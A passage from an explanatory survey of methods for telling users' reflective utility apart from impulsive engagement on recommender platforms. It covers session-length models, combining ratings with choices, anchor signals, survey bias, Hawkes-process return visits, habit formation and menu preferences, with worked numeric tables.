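The platform observes t but not the number of wanted items, whose average depends on p and q. If p and q are equal, the average is (t + 1)/2. Otherwise, with β = q/p, it is

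t × βᵗ/(βᵗ − 1) − 1/(β − 1).

Kleinberg and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 uses these formulas to show how utility changes with session length. If v exceeds W, there are three cases:

- If q = p, utility rises with session length when v is greater than 2W, and not otherwise.
- If q > p, utility rises with session length once sessions are long enough. If v is also greater than 2W, it rises throughout.
- If q < p, utility falls with session length once sessions are long enough. If v is also less than 2W, it falls throughout.

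When p and q are equal, an extra item is as likely to belong to the overrun as to the wanted part of the session, so it changes the user's welfare by v/2 − W on average. When span is greater than moreishness, very long sessions are long mainly because the user wanted many items, so each extra item adds nearly v − W. When moreishness is greater, they are long mainly because of the overrun, so each extra item lowers welfare by nearly W.

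For the contented user (p = 0.2, q = 0.8) and the hooked user (p = 0.8, q = 0.2), both with v = 5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Items in the session | Contented user: wanted items | Contented user: utility | Hooked user: wanted items | Hooked user: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 38.3 | 1.3 | −3.3 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 78.3 | 1.3 | −13.3 |

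The two users would report the same satisfaction after one item, but after ten, one has gained 38.3 and the other, who is hooked, has lost 3.3. The hooked user still has reason to visit because the average visit is worth 1, but sessions of seven or more items leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the platform can conclude that its content has high value but is also very moreish.

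The theorem applies to one kind of user and content at a time. If half a platform's users were contented and half were hooked, average satisfaction would be 4 after one-item sessions and 17.5 after ten-item sessions. The platform would see average satisfaction rise with session length and might conclude its content was harmless, even though long sessions hurt half its users.

The answers must also account for the outside option. If users reported only how much they enjoyed the content, the hooked user's answers would level off at about 6.7 and never turn negative. The platform could still tell the two users apart, but it would not learn that long sessions made one of them worse off.

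### Regretted time

A platform can also ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did stay. Researchers call the difference "regretful use". In the session model, it averages p/(1 − p) items, which is the length of the overrun. If users regret R items per session on average, then

p = R/(1 + R).

The contented user regrets a quarter of an item per session, which gives p = 0.2, and the hooked user regrets four items, which gives p = 0.8. Together with the session data, the answer distinguishes the two users.

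Kleinberg and colleagues warn against setting out to minimize regretted time. A user who never opens the app regrets nothing, so a platform could eliminate regretted time by driving everyone away. Some regretted time may also be worth accepting for better content. In the earlier example where content that was more moreish was also more enjoyable, utility peaked at z = 0.5, where users would regret one item per session. Visits at z = 0 and z = 0.75 gave users the same utility, although they would regret nothing in the first case and three items in the second.

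Regretted time also misses harm that does not involve impulse. Viewers of the padded tutorial series would report no regretted time, although the concise version would have been worth 3 more to them.

### Combining ratings with choices

When users choose from a list, ratings can provide the missing information. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a user who has consumed an item rates it according to a feedback score, F. It has the same form as the choice score, C = c × e + (1 − c) × m, but a different weight:

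F = f × e + (1 − f) × m

The model assumes that the feedback weight f is greater than the choice weight c, because people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. Ratings may still reflect some temptation.

With two scores for each item, the platform can solve for both unknowns. Multiplying F by (1 − c) and C by (1 − f) and subtracting the second from the first eliminates m and leaves (f − c) × e. Therefore

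e = [(1 − c)F − (1 − f)C]/(f − c).

The same method gives m = (fC − cF)/(f − c). Three invented items show how this works for a user with c = 0.25 and f = 0.75:

| Item | Enrichment (e) | Temptation (m) | Choice score (C) | Feedback score (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Prank video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Talent show clip | 5 | 12 | 10.25 | 6.75 |

If the platform offers the lecture and the prank video, the user clicks on the prank video. From the two scores, the formula gives an enrichment of (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2)/0.5 = 8 for the lecture and (0.75 × 3.5 − 0.25 × 6.5)/0.5 = 2 for the prank video, which are the correct values. The formula for m also gives the correct values, 0 for the lecture and 8 for the prank video.

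Ratings alone would have ranked these two items correctly, but they would have misplaced the talent show clip. The clip is so tempting that the user rates it above the lecture, although it is worth less to them. The formula corrects for the temptation and gives the clip an enrichment of 5.

The calculation depends on knowing the weights, or at least how they compare. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (1 − f) gives

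e = (rF − C)/(r − 1), where r = (1 − c)/(1 − f).

Temptation counts r times as much in choosing as in rating, and here r is 3. If the platform assumed that r was 2, it would estimate the lecture's enrichment at 10 instead of 8. If it assumed that r was above 11, it would wrongly rank the talent show clip above the lecture. Treating ratings as a pure measure of enrichment, as Anwar and colleagues did with the MovieLens data, amounts to assuming that r is infinite.

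If the weights are equal, r is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Every item then has the same feedback score as choice score, so ratings add no information beyond the choices. Weights that are close together make the estimate of e sensitive to errors in the feedback score. With c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, an error of 1 in the feedback score changes the estimate by 1.5. With f = 0.35, it changes the estimate by 7.5.

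Even if the weights are unknown, an item that users rate above another but choose less readily must be more enriching, as long as f is greater than c. The lecture and the prank video are such a pair. When users choose one item more readily and also rate it higher, as they do with the talent show clip over the lecture, the weights are needed to tell which is more enriching.

### Estimating enrichment and temptation from data

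A real platform does not observe the scores directly. Clicks show only which of the available options had the highest choice score, and each user rates only a few items. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate all the unknowns together.

Their algorithm represents each user by two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation, and each item by two matching lists. To calculate an item's enrichment for a user, it multiplies their enrichment lists entry by entry and adds the results. It calculates temptation the same way. The first entry in each of a user's lists is always 1, so the first entry in each of an item's lists represents its appeal to everyone, and the remaining entries represent differences in taste.

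The algorithm starts with a guess for each number and for each user's c and f, and adjusts them step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two errors. One is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The other is a penalty for each item that the user passed over but whose estimated choice score is higher than that of the option they took. (The published formula gives this penalty the wrong sign, presumably by mistake.)

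The second error also depends on outside options. The algorithm estimates the mean and spread of their choice scores under the assumptions described earlier, but the platform may need a survey to learn their average enrichment. The method can therefore rely on self-reports both for ratings of the platform's items and for the value of what users do elsewhere. It also assumes that the platform can convert each rating back into a feedback score.

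Anwar and colleagues do not prove that the data identify these quantities. Their only theorem concerns the greedy policy, which takes the quantities as known. At least one ambiguity would remain with any amount of data. Swapping enrichment and temptation for every option, and replacing each user's c and f with 1 − c and 1 − f, would leave every choice and rating unchanged. The assumption that f is greater than c rules out the swapped version, but the published algorithm has no step that enforces that assumption.

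The simulations described earlier suggest that the algorithm's estimates can be useful, but Anwar and colleagues do not report how close those estimates came to the true values.

### Anchor signals

Pressing some buttons is close to answering a survey question. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a measure of value around Twitter's "See less often" button, which users could press on a notification recommending a tweet. They treat value as a yes-or-no variable that the platform never observes. The button is an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the designer knows or is willing to assume. Here, the researchers assume that users never press it on a notification they value.

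The platform can use the anchor to work out what other behaviour means. Suppose users click on 1,000 notifications, and the platform has estimated that they do not value 400 of them. Users press the button on 40. Assuming they press it only on notifications they do not value, they press it on one in ten of those 400. Suppose users also looked at 200 of the 1,000 notifications for more than 12 seconds, and pressed the button on 2 of these. At the same rate, about 20 of the 200 were unvalued, so users valued about 90% of the notifications they lingered on.

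Milli and colleagues prove that this kind of inference gives a unique answer under three conditions:

- Whatever else the user does, they are more or less likely to press the button depending on whether they value the item.
- Pressing the button does not itself cause any of the other recorded behaviour.
- Once a user has pressed the button, whatever they did beforehand to inform that decision, such as clicking, says nothing more about whether they value the item.

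The proof also takes several quantities as given, including the overall share of valued items and how often users click on items they do and do not value. Milli and colleagues set the share of valued items at 50%. To estimate the click rates, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had selected, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. They call this a rough heuristic and note that if the algorithm had learned to maximize clicks, people might click on its selections more often for reasons other than value, which would include temptation.

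They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The estimated probability that a user valued a notification was 65% if they clicked on it, 77% if they watched a video in the tweet and 93% if they replied. These results depend heavily on how the model links the behaviours. An earlier version did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. In that version, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification from 50% to 32%.

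Impulse could undermine the method in a similar way. Suppose people in the worked example rarely press the button on content that has drawn them in, even if they do not value it, so that they press it on only 1% of the unvalued notifications they linger on. The same two presses would then imply that all 200 were unvalued, instead of 20. The anchor's main assumption would still hold, because nobody would have pressed the button on anything they valued. The error comes from assuming that lingering does not affect whether people press the button.

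Positive signals make worse anchors than negative ones. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Meta has found that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

### How many people answer, and which ones?

Few users answer surveys. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), Li, He and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, report that their platform shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that readers of POPROX, a news recommender built for research, also rarely answered its weekly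 surveys.

This makes Theorem 5.1 hard to apply. About 3% of the contented and hooked users' sessions last exactly ten items. If one session in 10,000 produced an answer, a million sessions would yield about 100 answers, and only about three would concern ten-item sessions.

Platforms therefore train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items this way. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions can still improve averages over millions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to how one person feels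 about one video.

Surveys about the whole experience can rarely be used to judge a change to ranking, because such changes seldom affect general satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect (Cunningham et al.).

Users who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Platforms can show surveys at random, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an advantage over buttons that a minority of users press often. But the responses can still be skewed, because users choose whether to answer. Suppose half of users answer 3% of surveys and dislike 40% of what they see, while the other half answer 1% and dislike 20%. On average, users dislike 30% of what they see, but 35% of the survey answers will be negative.

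*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TikTok, corrects for this by predicting how likely each user is to answer and weighting each response by the inverse of that probability. In the example, an answer from the second group would count three times as much as one from the first, which restores the average of 30%. After TikTok added the resulting predictions to its ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

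Weighting works only if, among users and videos that look alike to the model, whether a user answers is unrelated to what they would say. Impulse could violate this condition, because someone scrolling compulsively may swipe past a survey they would have answered in a calmer moment. The data would then be missing the sessions they would most regret. Yu and colleagues' model predicts responses mainly from features of the user and the video, such as how many surveys the user has answered before, and these may not reveal the user's state at that moment.

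Unrepresentative answers can also affect what the platform shows next. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, simulated recommenders that ask users what they would like to see. Ignoring selection bias in the early answers made overrepresented items even more prominent in later recommendations, and correcting for the bias reduced this effect.

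### When the answers are impulsive too

Even a complete set of answers would not help if the impulsive self gave them. Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, once they have watched seven seconds or half of it. This avoids memory errors but leaves little time for reflection. In Anwar and colleagues' model, asking then could bring f close to c, where ratings add little information beyond choices.

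Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire against users' behaviour. Users engaged more with videos they said they were satisfied with than with the average video, and less with videos they said they were dissatisfied with. This suggests that people do not answer at random. But it cannot show that the questionnaire would detect content that is engaging and bad for the user, because a good questionnaire should show low satisfaction with such content despite high engagement.

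The wording of survey questions also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. The first asked whether a video was worth the user's time, the second how well it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it.

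A model without any survey answers predicted with 78% accuracy whether users would come back the next day. Adding the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues built the question about returning into the platform's ranking. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

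The survey question that best predicts whether users return is not necessarily the best measure of reflective utility. Someone can correctly predict that they will go back to a feed they would rather avoid. "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to the models' definition of utility because it prompts users to compare the video with their outside option. Its failure to predict return could mean that the answers are noisy, or that people often return for reasons other than having spent their time well.

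A platform could investigate by asking some users about the same videos again a day later. If it trusted the later answers as a measure of enrichment, it could use them to estimate r in the formula above, since r = (C − e)/(F − e). For the lecture, r = (2 − 8)/(6 − 8) = 3. One item is enough in principle, but in practice the platform would need many to average out errors. It would also need numerical estimates of the choice scores.

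### Ranking by surveys and engagement together

Recent systems add survey predictions to engagement-based ranking instead of replacing it. Kuaishou's system has a separate part that learns only from questionnaires, so that the far more numerous clicks do not outweigh them. The main ranking model is then trained to move towards the preferences learned from the questionnaires. In week-long tests on two parts of the platform, watch time rose by about 0.5%. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one test and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%.

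Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar change, using surveys that ask users how well a video matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules classified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed 48.3% of the time. With a model trained on survey answers, agreement rose to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

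In both cases, engagement and reported satisfaction rose together. In the session model's terms, the platforms may have moved along a part of the content manifold where the two are aligned. But both companies measured satisfaction with the same kind of quick, in-feed question they had used to train their systems. If tempting videos also get good ratings in the moment, both measures could have risen while reflective utility fell.

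Later work can also return to measuring success by engagement. *DrEM* (2026) tests a further improvement to Kuaishou's questionnaire-based system and reports gains in what it calls user satisfaction metrics. These are retention, time in the app, views, likes, follows and comments, and none of them comes from survey answers.

Asking people what they want from their feed separates the question from the temptation more than asking how they feel about the current video. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among types of content to show how much of each they wanted to see. With only ten coins, they could not ask for more of everything.

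The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category at most one coin. Comparing engagement with coin allocations identifies people who act against their stated wishes, which neither measure could do alone. But it finds conflicts in only one direction, and the researchers had to decide in advance which news was low quality.

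## Can return visits separate utility from impulse?

Few users answer surveys, but a platform can record how often every user comes back. In the session model, the reflective self alone decides whether to visit, while impulse also affects how long the visit lasts. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of visitors alongside the length of their sessions. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform may have made its content more moreish and left its users worse off.

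### Longer sessions, fewer visitors

When all users are alike, this signal comes too late, because they all stop visiting at once. Kleinberg and colleagues' example therefore gives users different outside options, with values of W spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Span is 0.5, and more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, with v = 1 + 0.7p. A user visits if W is at most 2v/T, the value of the visit per item consumed. Once p is high enough, session length grows faster than value, and the users with the best outside options leave first.

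Kleinberg and colleagues plot this example, and their equations give the following numbers. The last two columns are averages over all users, including those who stay away:

| Moreishness (p) | Share who visit | Session length of visitors | Items consumed per user | Reflective utility per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
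| 0.6 | 62% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

Average utility peaks when p is about 0.27 and total consumption peaks at about 0.4, but visitors' sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 0.81, when nobody visits any more. A platform that maximized total consumption would therefore give users about 6% less utility than they could have had, while one that maximized only the session length of those who still visit would leave users with almost none.

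The signal works only if some users are close to leaving. If everyone's W were between 0.2 and 0.5 instead, nobody would leave until p passed 0.81, and the platform would see only longer sessions.

Even a clear signal does not prove that impulse is responsible. Suppose that nothing on the platform is moreish, but the platform pads its content, raising its span from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowering its value from 1 to 0.8. With the original range of outside options, sessions double from two items to four and the share of people who visit falls from 100% to 60%. Average utility falls from 0.50 to 0.36, although users with a W below 0.6 are better off, because they have little else to do and now have more to watch. The fall in visits shows that some people are worse off, but not why, or whether the others are too.

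Return visits provide even limited evidence of utility only if the reflective self decides when to visit, and the TikTok viewing histories described earlier cast some doubt on that. If impulse can lead users to open the app as well as stay on it, a platform needs some way to distinguish impulsive visits from deliberate ones.

### How one visit triggers another

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose separating utility from impulse by the timing of return visits. They assume that a moreish session makes the user more likely to return for only a short time, while a high-utility session has a longer-lasting effect. They also object that in the session model a user either visits or stays away, whereas real users visit more or less often depending on their satisfaction.

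Their model is a Hawkes process, which describes events that make further events more likely. Earthquakes are a standard example, since each one temporarily raises the chance of another. Applied to visits, the process has a rate, which is the expected number of visits per unit of time:

rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of a × b × e^(−b × s)

Here s is the time since a given past visit, and μ is the base rate at which the user would visit without the influence of past visits. Each visit raises the rate by a × b, and the increase then fades at a speed set by b. The average number of further visits that each visit directly triggers over time is a. If a is zero, past visits have no effect and the rate stays at μ.

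Agarwal and colleagues give each visit two such effects, one impulsive and one based on utility:

rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of [a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁ × s) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂ × s)]

The impulsive effect fades faster, so b₁ is greater than b₂. In most of their experiments, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, so that each effect triggers a quarter of a visit on average. A single visit then raises the rate by these amounts:

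| Time since the visit | Impulsive term | Utility term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.034 |

The impulsive term starts four times as large as the utility term. After two time units, the impulsive term has fallen by 99.97% and the utility term by 86%, so the utility term is about 100 times as large. If the model is right, almost all the visits that a session triggers after such a delay are therefore due to its utility.

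The size of each effect depends on the items the user saw in a session. The model represents each item by a list of features and each user by two lists of tastes, one for moreishness and one for utility. It averages the features of the session's items and compares the average with each list of tastes. In the experiments, a perfect match gives an effect of 0.5, an unrelated session 0.25, and a session opposed to the user's tastes 0. Limiting each effect to 0.5 keeps a₁ + a₂ from exceeding 1. Above 1, each visit would trigger more than one further visit on average, and visits would multiply without end.

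The timing of return visits can distinguish clickbait from language lessons even when both lead to the same total number of visits. If a clickbait session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a lesson has the two values swapped, a hundred sessions of either kind directly trigger 50 further visits on average. After clickbait, about 39 of the 50 come within half a time unit and only one comes after more than two units. After lessons, about 24 come within half a unit and five come after more than two.

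### When the data determine both effects

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable, so that two different sets of tastes, decay rates and base rates cannot produce the same pattern of visits. This is the result that the session model lacked, where swapping moreishness and span left every session length equally likely. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The platform knows every item's features, and a₁ and a₂ depend on them in a linear way. Only the user's tastes are unknown. Agarwal and colleagues expect that other one-to-one relationships would also work.
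- What the platform shows at a given moment does not depend on when the user visited in the past. It may depend on the user's tastes or on chance.
- The content varies enough to reveal every taste. If comedy and sport always appeared together in the same proportions, nobody could tell which of them brought the user back.
- The content stays the same for at least one stretch of time, as when a feed does not refresh between two visits in quick succession.
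- The two decay rates are positive and different.

The first step of the proof is to find the decay rates. For a given kind of session, the effect on the visit rate is the sum of two fading curves. Long after the visit, only the slower curve is left, so its decay rate and height give b₂ and a₂. Subtracting it from the total leaves the faster curve, which gives b₁ and a₁. The formal argument uses a 1961 theorem by Henry Teicher, which implies that two different sums of this kind cannot produce the same curve.

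The second step finds the tastes. Once the decay rates are known, any two candidate lists of tastes would have to give the same effects for every session the user has seen. If the sessions vary enough, only one list can do that, much as ten sufficiently different receipts determine the prices of ten products. (The published proof uses one symbol for both the date of a visit and the time since it, but the argument still works if one separates them.)

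The data alone cannot show which curve represents impulse. Swapping the two curves' labels would not change the probability of any visit, so the modeler has to assume that the faster curve is impulse.

A second theorem shows that maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, gets arbitrarily close to the true values as the number of visits grows.

### Simulated visits

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user who followed their model. The catalogue had 1,000 items with ten features each, and each session had one to six items chosen at random. They generated visits in batches of 1,000 sessions and plotted the estimation errors for about 100 to 1,000 batches. The errors were roughly 1% to 10% and shrank as the data grew.

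That is far more data than one person can supply. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 27 years to produce 100 batches. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool people who behave alike and treat them as one "super user", but the estimates would describe the group rather than any one member. If some members came back for the utility and others on impulse, the tastes estimated from their pooled data could be wrong for both.

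The method also needs the two effects to fade at clearly different speeds. Agarwal and colleagues varied one decay rate, b₁, while holding the other, b₂, at 1 and using 1,024 batches. When the two rates were equal, the estimates of the user's tastes were very inaccurate, although those of the base rate and decay rates were still reasonably accurate. The errors fell sharply as the gap widened and levelled off once b₁ was about 4.

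The two effects can't be separated if both rates equal b, because the two terms then add up to (a₁ + a₂) × b × e^(−b × s), which depends only on the sum of the effects. A session with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1 produces the same visits as one with the values swapped, so the clickbait and the language lesson are again indistinguishable. When the rates are close but not equal, the theorem still holds, but the platform needs much more data to tell the curves apart.

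In two further experiments, Agarwal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ten items. Their utility ranking chose the items with the highest estimated utility, while a stand-in for an engagement ranking chose those that best fitted the sum of the user's impulse and utility tastes. They measured utility by a₂, and their utility ranking reached the maximum of 0.5 throughout. The engagement ranking did well when impulse and utility favoured similar items, but even a slight conflict nearly halved its utility. The drop was probably so abrupt because of how they built the catalogue. Each item was a slight variation on one of ten unrelated types. One type matched the user's utility tastes, and another appealed mainly to impulse. Once the two sets of tastes conflicted, items of the impulsive type tended to score higher than the useful ones and push them out of the top ten.

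The engagement ranking also did badly when few items in the catalogue suited the user's utility tastes, and improved as the share of such items rose. These comparisons depend on how the researchers defined engagement. They did not model engagement, and a platform's actual measure might give the two lists different weights. They also have not tested the model on real users.

### What to do with the estimates

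A platform that could estimate both effects would still have to choose what to maximize. Agarwal and colleagues warn against maximizing daily active users, because a platform can raise that number with moreish content. If every session has the same effects, the long-run visit rate is μ/(1 − a₁ − a₂). With their base rate of 0.3, content with a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.2 produces one visit per time unit. Content with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.5 is much more useful but produces only 0.75. Retention therefore has the same weakness as session length if the platform does not separate the causes of return visits.

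They also consider maximizing total utility over time, which depends on both the utility of each visit and the number of visits. By this measure, some moreishness can help. Content with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.4 attracts 1.5 visits per time unit, for a total utility of 0.6. Content with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.5 provides more utility per visit but attracts only 0.6 visits, for a total of 0.3.

This calculation leaves out the outside option. Utility in the model is never negative, so every extra visit counts as a gain, even if the user had something better to do. In the session model, the extra visits could easily be worth less to the user than the outside option. To apply the objective responsibly, a platform would have to subtract the value of the user's time, which return visits do not measure.

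### Is the slow effect utility?

The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow effect utility is an assumption, and it could be wrong because the slow effect could include things other than utility or the fast effect could include some utility.

Useful content can have a small a₂ because it gives people no reason to come back. A video on fixing a leaking tap, for example, may be the best thing someone watches all month. A steadily satisfied user may also have a small a₂. In the session model, the reflective self visits whenever the expected value is high enough, regardless of how recently it last visited. If its alternatives varied at random from day to day, its visits would show up in the base rate μ, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as a side issue. Their slow effect makes more sense for users who are still learning what the platform is worth, so that a good session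 encourages them to return.

Conversely, a slow effect can come from habit. Suppose a short clip triggers 0.05 later visits because the user values it and 0.35 because it strengthens a habit of checking the app, and that both effects fade at the same slow rate. The method would estimate a₂ at 0.4 and rank the clip above a lesson with a true utility effect of 0.3. More data would not correct this ranking and would make the platform more confident in it.

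The harm this does depends on what causes the habit. If every visit strengthened the habit equally, regardless of content, the platform could in principle estimate that effect and subtract it, leaving the ranking of items unchanged. The ranking goes wrong when some content is more habit-forming than other content, which is what would worry critics of short-form video.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their model can describe moreish sessions that keep bringing a user back through a series of short-lived effects, but it excludes long-term addiction, in which visits may no longer depend on the user's experience. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to utility than engagement. That may be true, but the correlation could hold across all content and still fail for the items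 that form the strongest habits.

Live recommenders also break the assumption that content is independent of past visits, since most respond to what the user did recently. Suppose someone on holiday opens an app more often than usual, and the platform responds by showing more comedy. The extra visits would then be wrongly attributed to the comedy instead of the holiday. A platform could reduce this error by choosing the content of a small share of sessions at random, as the researchers did in their simulations.

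Daily routines cause a similar error. If someone opens the app on the train every morning, a model with a constant base rate may attribute today's visit to yesterday's content. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate vary with time. This would help with regular patterns such as commuting, but not with changes the platform cannot anticipate.

### Adding habit to the model

The field experiment on digital addiction described earlier shows that habits can last long enough to be mistaken for utility. Allcott and colleagues paid participants to cut their social media use, and the participants were still using it less weeks after the payments ended, even though the payments had not made the content any less useful. In a Hawkes model with a slow enough decay rate, fewer visits in one month lead to fewer in the next, and the model would attribute this effect to utility.

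Allcott and colleagues' own model keeps habit and temptation separate. Past use builds up a stock of habit, h, which changes from one three-week period to the next according to

next h = ρ × (h + x),

where x is current use and ρ, which is below 1, determines how much of the habit survives. A larger stock makes each additional minute of use more attractive. Temptation also increases use, but only at the moment of choice. When people plan their use in advance, they leave it out.

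Participants predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately, but barely acted on that knowledge. Someone who took habits fully into account would have started cutting down as soon as they heard about the coming payments, to make the paid weeks easier. Their response was 12% of what the model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero.

If people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit entirely, and use costs nothing, the model gives

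x = (taste + temptation + ζ × h)/n,

where ζ is the strength of habit and n measures how quickly interest declines with further use. A person with a taste of 3 and a temptation of 1 therefore behaves exactly like one with a taste of 4 and no temptation. Changes in use over time can reveal the habit, but the other two still appear only as a sum. Allcott and colleagues needed a second treatment, which let people restrict their future use, to measure temptation.

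They estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, but would account for only 22 without habit.

Even a perfect measure of habit would not show whether the habit is good for the user. In the model, the stock of habit can also raise or lower utility directly. Someone who has used a platform for years may have learned which accounts are worth following, or may have grown bored with everything on it. Users who ignore this effect when choosing behave the same in either case.

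A habitual user may still get a lot out of the platform. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems on social media at about $20 billion a year for US users, under simplifying assumptions. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide US users with between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year. If both figures are roughly right, many return visits mix value with overuse, so classifying each visit as either utility or impulse would be too simple.

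### Habitual and goal-directed control

A model from computational neuroscience describes how such habits could form in response to a recommender. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who value each action in two ways. The habitual value summarizes how rewarding the action has been in the past. The goal-directed value comes from planning ahead, using what the user has learned about the action's consequences. The user combines them as

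combined value = g × (goal-directed value) + (1 − g) × (habitual value),

where g is the weight on planning.

Suppose opening an app has a habitual value of 5 and a goal-directed value of −3, while going for a run has values of 1 and 4. At g = 0.25, the app scores 3 and the run 1.75, so the user opens the app. At g = 0.5, the scores are 1 and 2.5, so the user goes for a run.

The formula resembles the choice score in the item-choice model, but the habitual value changes gradually with what the platform has shown the user, rather than being a fixed property of the content. If the feed suddenly got worse, a user who planned ahead could stop visiting as soon as they noticed, but a habitual user would keep coming back until enough disappointing visits had weakened the habit. In this model, the unreflective part of the user has the long memory, which is the reverse of what Agarwal and colleagues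 assume. Researchers could test how much this matters by fitting the Hawkes model to visits from simulated users of this kind, whose goal-directed values they would know.

In Livella and colleagues' simulation, a user can pursue a healthy goal, wait or use social media. A short session has, for example, a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have harmful aftereffects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximized engagement, users who found most content highly addictive mostly settled into choosing short-term rewards too often. Users who found most content not addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either type alternated between social media and healthier activities.

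The researchers then paired the engagement-maximizing part of the recommender with a second part, which was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when they stayed too long. This reduced addictive behaviour, but many users eventually left altogether. When both parts learned from every interaction, use was more stable and moderate, and this result held when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16. Some users remained addicted under difficult conditions.

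The second part of the recommender can protect users only because the simulation specifies in advance which sessions are too long. A real platform that penalized every long session would also cut short sessions that users were glad they had.

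## What do advance choices and interface changes reveal?

Choices made well in advance are easier to interpret than return visits, which may result from impulse. When someone decides on Monday what to watch on Friday, or sets a time limit before opening an app, the impulsive self has little to react to, so the choice mostly shows what the reflective self wants. If the person later acts differently, that is evidence of impulse, as long as nothing else has changed, such as their mood or what they know about the content.

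In the film rentals described in the first section, Milkman and colleagues (2009) found that customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, longer than "want" films, such as action movies. The difference shrank as customers gained experience with the service, which suggests that people can learn to anticipate their own impulses. But customers may also keep documentaries longer because they suit fewer evenings than action movies do, so the delay alone does not prove that temptation was the cause.

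### Preferring a smaller menu

Gul and Pesendorfer's model reveals temptation through a single kind of advance choice, the choice between menus. Let u be what an option is worth to a person and t its temptation. Faced with a menu, the person takes the option with the highest u + t, which is the choice rule of the item-choice model with equal weights. In advance, the person values the menu at

(highest u + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu).

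If the person will choose the most tempting option, its temptation cancels out of the formula, and the menu is worth that option's u. If they will choose something else, the menu is worth the chosen option's u minus the effort of resisting.

Suppose that salad has u = 5 and t = 0, and chips have u = 2. The table compares mildly tempting chips with very tempting ones:

| Menu | Value if chips have t = 2 | Value if chips have t = 4 |
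|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 5 |
| Chips only | 2 | 2 |
| Salad and chips | 5 − 2 = 3 (eats the salad) | 6 − 4 = 2 (eats the chips) |

In both cases, the diner would rather have the menu without chips. If neither food were tempting, a menu would be worth as much as its best option, so adding chips could never make it worse. In this model, wanting a smaller menu is therefore a sign of temptation.

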